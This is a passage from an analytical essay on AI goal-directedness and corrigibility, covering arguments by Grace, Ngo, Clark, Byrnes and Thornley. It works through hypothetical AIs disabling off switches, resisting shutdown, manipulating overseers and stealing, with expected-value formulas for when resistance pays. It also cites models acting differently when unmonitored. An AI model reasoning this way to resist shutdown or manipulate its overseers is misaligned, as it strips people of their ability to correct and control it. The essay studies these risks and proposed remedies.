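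Her more realistic example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership. It offers to buy the basic membership for $5 a week, then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Some utility function over histories ranks this sequence first. But if the program is built to favour memberships, better memberships and saving money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards.

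A system in this position might correct itself, if it can notice the conflict and change. Its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more consistent competitors. For example, a system may be indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. Grace guesses that correction will more likely lead it to settle on a rate of twelve than to value one particular series of trades, or something unrelated like riding dolphins. It will then want much the same things as before, but waste less in getting them. So she expects coherence to make systems more goal-directed on average, and thinks that few would end up like the twitching robot.

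She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and observes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. It also doesn't remove every odd preference. A system that consistently trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no internal conflict to resolve, although its makers may want to change it.

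Grace distinguished weakly having goals, where outcomes sometimes influence a system's decisions, from strongly having them, where the system pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She argued that weak goals tend to become strong ones. Shah replied that this argument made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. He had been objecting to the earlier step from being intelligent to having even weak goals, which he still considered poorly supported.

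Ngo's more basic complaint was that he didn't know what Grace's claim meant, not that it was false, because nobody has explained what it is for a real system to be a maximiser except by pointing to its behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die from too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

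Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance if a theorem showed doctors that the best way to prioritise patients uses something like health points, even if terms like "damage" were left undefined. Ngo agreed that such a number could help with priorities. But he would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising health points, since the number doesn't describe cells or metabolism. He thought people make a similar mistake when they reason about the design of AI in terms of utilities.

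Ngo's complaint is a good reason not to apply Grace's argument to every intelligent system. It is weaker when someone can find the conflicting parts. If engineers could see that the gym assistant gives money a lot of weight in one piece of code and hardly any in another, they would know what Grace's pressure acts on. Her general argument only assumes such preferences, and finding them in a real system takes the kind of evidence that the comparative criterion requires.

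### How far a winning goal account reaches

With the comparative criterion, we support step 3 by showing that a particular goal explains a particular system's behavior better than a rival account can, rather than by deriving a utility function from axioms. If the system on the ring road heads for the lamp at fork after fork, wherever the builders put the dead end, we can expect it to do so at the next fork of the same kind. We can also expect it to use the usual means of reaching the lamp, such as turning back when a road is closed.

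But those tests don't show how far ahead the system looks, and instrumental subgoals depend heavily on that. Suppose a system cares about the next H steps and values every step at the lamp equally, and we put an off switch beside the road. There is a 10% chance that someone will press the switch before the system gains anything more, and disabling it would take 5 steps that the system could otherwise spend at the lamp. The system can expect 0.9H steps at the lamp if it leaves the switch alone and H − 5 if it disables it, so disabling it is better when H is more than 50.

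Two systems, one with H = 20 and one with H = 1,000, would take the same turn at every fork with no switch within reach. A goal account would get the same score on those forks with either value of H, so we couldn't use the scores to predict which system will disable the switch. We would have to include a switch in the tests, and even then a system might behave differently when the stakes were larger or when it believed nobody was watching.

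Chess programs raise a similar problem about scope. A commenter on Shah's post noted that these programs have become superhuman, yet none has tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory. "It wants to win" predicts their moves very well, but if we read that goal as covering the whole world, we would also expect them to seek more computing power. The obvious explanation is that they consider only moves on the board.

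Another commenter described how a game-playing program might shut down other programs anyway. It searches so widely that it fills the computer's memory, and the operating system closes another program to free space. The game-playing program can then search further and play better. If it learns from its own games, it may learn to search widely at the start, without representing the existence of the other program. Nobody reported that this had happened, and it depends on details of how the program and the operating system handle memory. But if it did happen, we might have predicted it from a mechanical account that included those details, and not from "it wants to win".

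### An argument built on "some goal"

In an August 2026 paper, Clark tries to draw a conclusion about risk without knowing which goal an AI has. Clark bases this on goal-directedness, defined as behaviour close to maximising some objective V, and cites formal measures that score a system against candidate utility functions. Clark accepts that such a score doesn't show that a particular V is the system's own, but says the main claim doesn't depend on showing this.

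The claim concerns people's power to override an AI, which Clark calls the veto. Let X* be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that someone does, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve X* − d, where d = vL. If intervention would harm the goal on average, L is positive, so the agent expects to achieve more when v is lower, whatever its goal is.

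This holds only under the conditions Clark sets out. Achieving the goal must require the agent to keep running for some time, and the goal must not depend on human existence and welfare. The agent's preferences must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The agent must also hold its goal as "settled", meaning that it doesn't expect people who override it to know better what its goal should be, or to catch mistakes it would otherwise make. Clark admits that these conditions make the claim nearly true by definition.

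A measure of goal-directedness doesn't show that a system's V meets the claim's conditions. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the highest possible MEG score for a single choice, but its goal may be complete after one step, leaving nothing for a veto to interrupt. The score also doesn't show whether a system welcomes correction. Two systems could pursue a goal equally well in testing, while one regards its overseers as a nuisance and the other relies on them to spot its errors. Clark is right that the claim holds for any V that meets the conditions, but we need other evidence that the system's V meets them.

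Even then, the claim says only that a lower v would be better for the agent, and Clark is clear that this doesn't settle what it will do. The agent could comply, make itself indispensable, try to influence its overseers, or try to remove their power. Clark compares each response with compliance by the formula

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the probability that the response works, Δ the loss it avoids, c its cost, p the probability that it provokes an intervention, and d′ the loss if it does.

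The off switch from before fits this formula, with X* = H, v = 0.1 and L = H, so d = 0.1H. If disabling the switch always works, R = 0.1H − 5, which is positive for H above 50, as we found. Now suppose it works 80% of the time, and otherwise someone notices and switches the system off at once. Then R = 0.08H − 5 − 0.2 × 0.9H = −0.1H − 5. This is negative for every H, because trying replaces a 10% risk of shutdown with a 20% risk, and the further ahead the system looks, the greater its expected loss from trying. In both cases d is 0.1H, but a system with H above 50 would disable the switch only in the first.

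Clark's other main claim is that an AI that correctly aims at human welfare would defeat its own purpose by getting rid of humanity, but might still gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. Suppose about one person in a million is an overseer, and the AI's goal is the sum of everyone's welfare. Even if manipulation destroyed the overseers' welfare entirely, that sum would fall by only about a millionth. The goal would therefore deter manipulation only when the AI expected to gain less than that.

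The calculation needs several assumptions, and Clark lists goals for which it fails, including those that give extra weight to the worst-off, those that treat the overseers' autonomy as a constraint, and those on which everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the system to account. This claim therefore depends heavily on which V the system has, and finding that it maximises some V is not enough to support it.

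It is also unclear how often AIs will treat their goals as settled. In the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent has a reason to keep its off switch working if it is uncertain about its goal and treats people's decisions as evidence about that goal. Clark conjectures that settled goals are the default, partly because today's training methods don't build in such uncertainty. But training from human feedback consists of people catching a model's mistakes, as Clark concedes, so it could teach a model to expect useful corrections. Clark cites a study of 25 frontier models in which five behaved differently when they appeared to be unmonitored, and only one gave clear signs of protecting its goals. Clark doesn't think this evidence decides the question.

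### Preferences that could permit shutdown

If nothing forces an AI's preferences to be about outcomes, designers may be able to give it other preferences, including some that make it easier to shut down. Byrnes sketched one way in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). His example is an AI that wants paperclips but also lets people switch it off. It gives each plan one score for how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control", then picks the plan with the best combined score.

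A preference for people remaining in control can't be a ranking of future states. An AI could take control from people today and give it back in a hundred years. If it cared only about paperclips and who was in control at the end, it would prefer that plan if it produced more paperclips. An AI that cared about people *remaining* in control would rank the plan lower because people would lack control for those hundred years.

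Byrnes thinks an AI like this usually wouldn't remove its concern for human control, because a plan to do so would itself score very badly on control, though the AI might still change itself by accident. He sees it as an open problem how the AI should learn the idea of human control, and what it should do in strange situations where the idea no longer clearly applies. He also accepts that an AI with no interest in human control would make more paperclips.

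How the AI combines the scores also matters. Byrnes suggests a weighted average "or something more complicated". With a weighted average, enough extra paperclips could outweigh any loss of human control. To prevent that, a designer would have to cap the paperclip score or require every plan to keep humans in control.

Earlier work on corrigibility had already moved beyond preferences over states, so that move alone doesn't solve the problem. One commenter found the proposal far too abstract and wanted Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as a formula in a toy world, so that others could try to break it. That demand is fair, because the sketch shows that the axioms allow such preferences but not that anyone can specify them.

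The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a simpler condition. He would train agents to have preferences only between histories in which they run for the same length of time before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer one two-step history to another, but has no preference between any one-step history and any two-step history. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and Clark acknowledges that the veto argument doesn't apply to it.

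By "no preference" Thornley means that the agent chooses at random, but he argues that this wouldn't make it resist shutdown half the time, because in practice resisting and not resisting both leave some chance of every length. He argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between things it has no preference between, just as someone with no favourite among five flavours of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one. So the agent compares its options separately for each length and ignores how likely each length is.

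In his example, an agent wants paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes it likely to run for longer.

| Option | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip whichever length occurs. We might never see this difference by watching the two agents make paperclips, but we would see it if we offered them this choice.

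Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to have such preferences by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. No one knows whether the method works for much more capable systems. Critics of incomplete preferences point out that an agent with them may make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it.

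The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off however long it runs. This can be false if surviving an attempt to resist would be a sign that the agent is powerful. Suppose an agent that had resisted and survived could expect to make ten paperclips in the second step. Then resisting is better if the agent runs for two steps, and we can no longer use the comparison above to predict what it will do. Thornley thinks such an agent would at most put very little effort into resisting. The agent might also block a shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it, so he recommends several ways to switch it off.

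Ignoring the odds of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will add another $100 later if it is still running. Honest work carries a 1% chance of early shutdown, and theft a 99% chance. The user can expect about $100 from honest work and about $3 from theft, but the agent steals because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people could then switch the agent off and retrain it to care about the law. This is a good answer for small thefts but a much weaker one for harm that nobody can undo.
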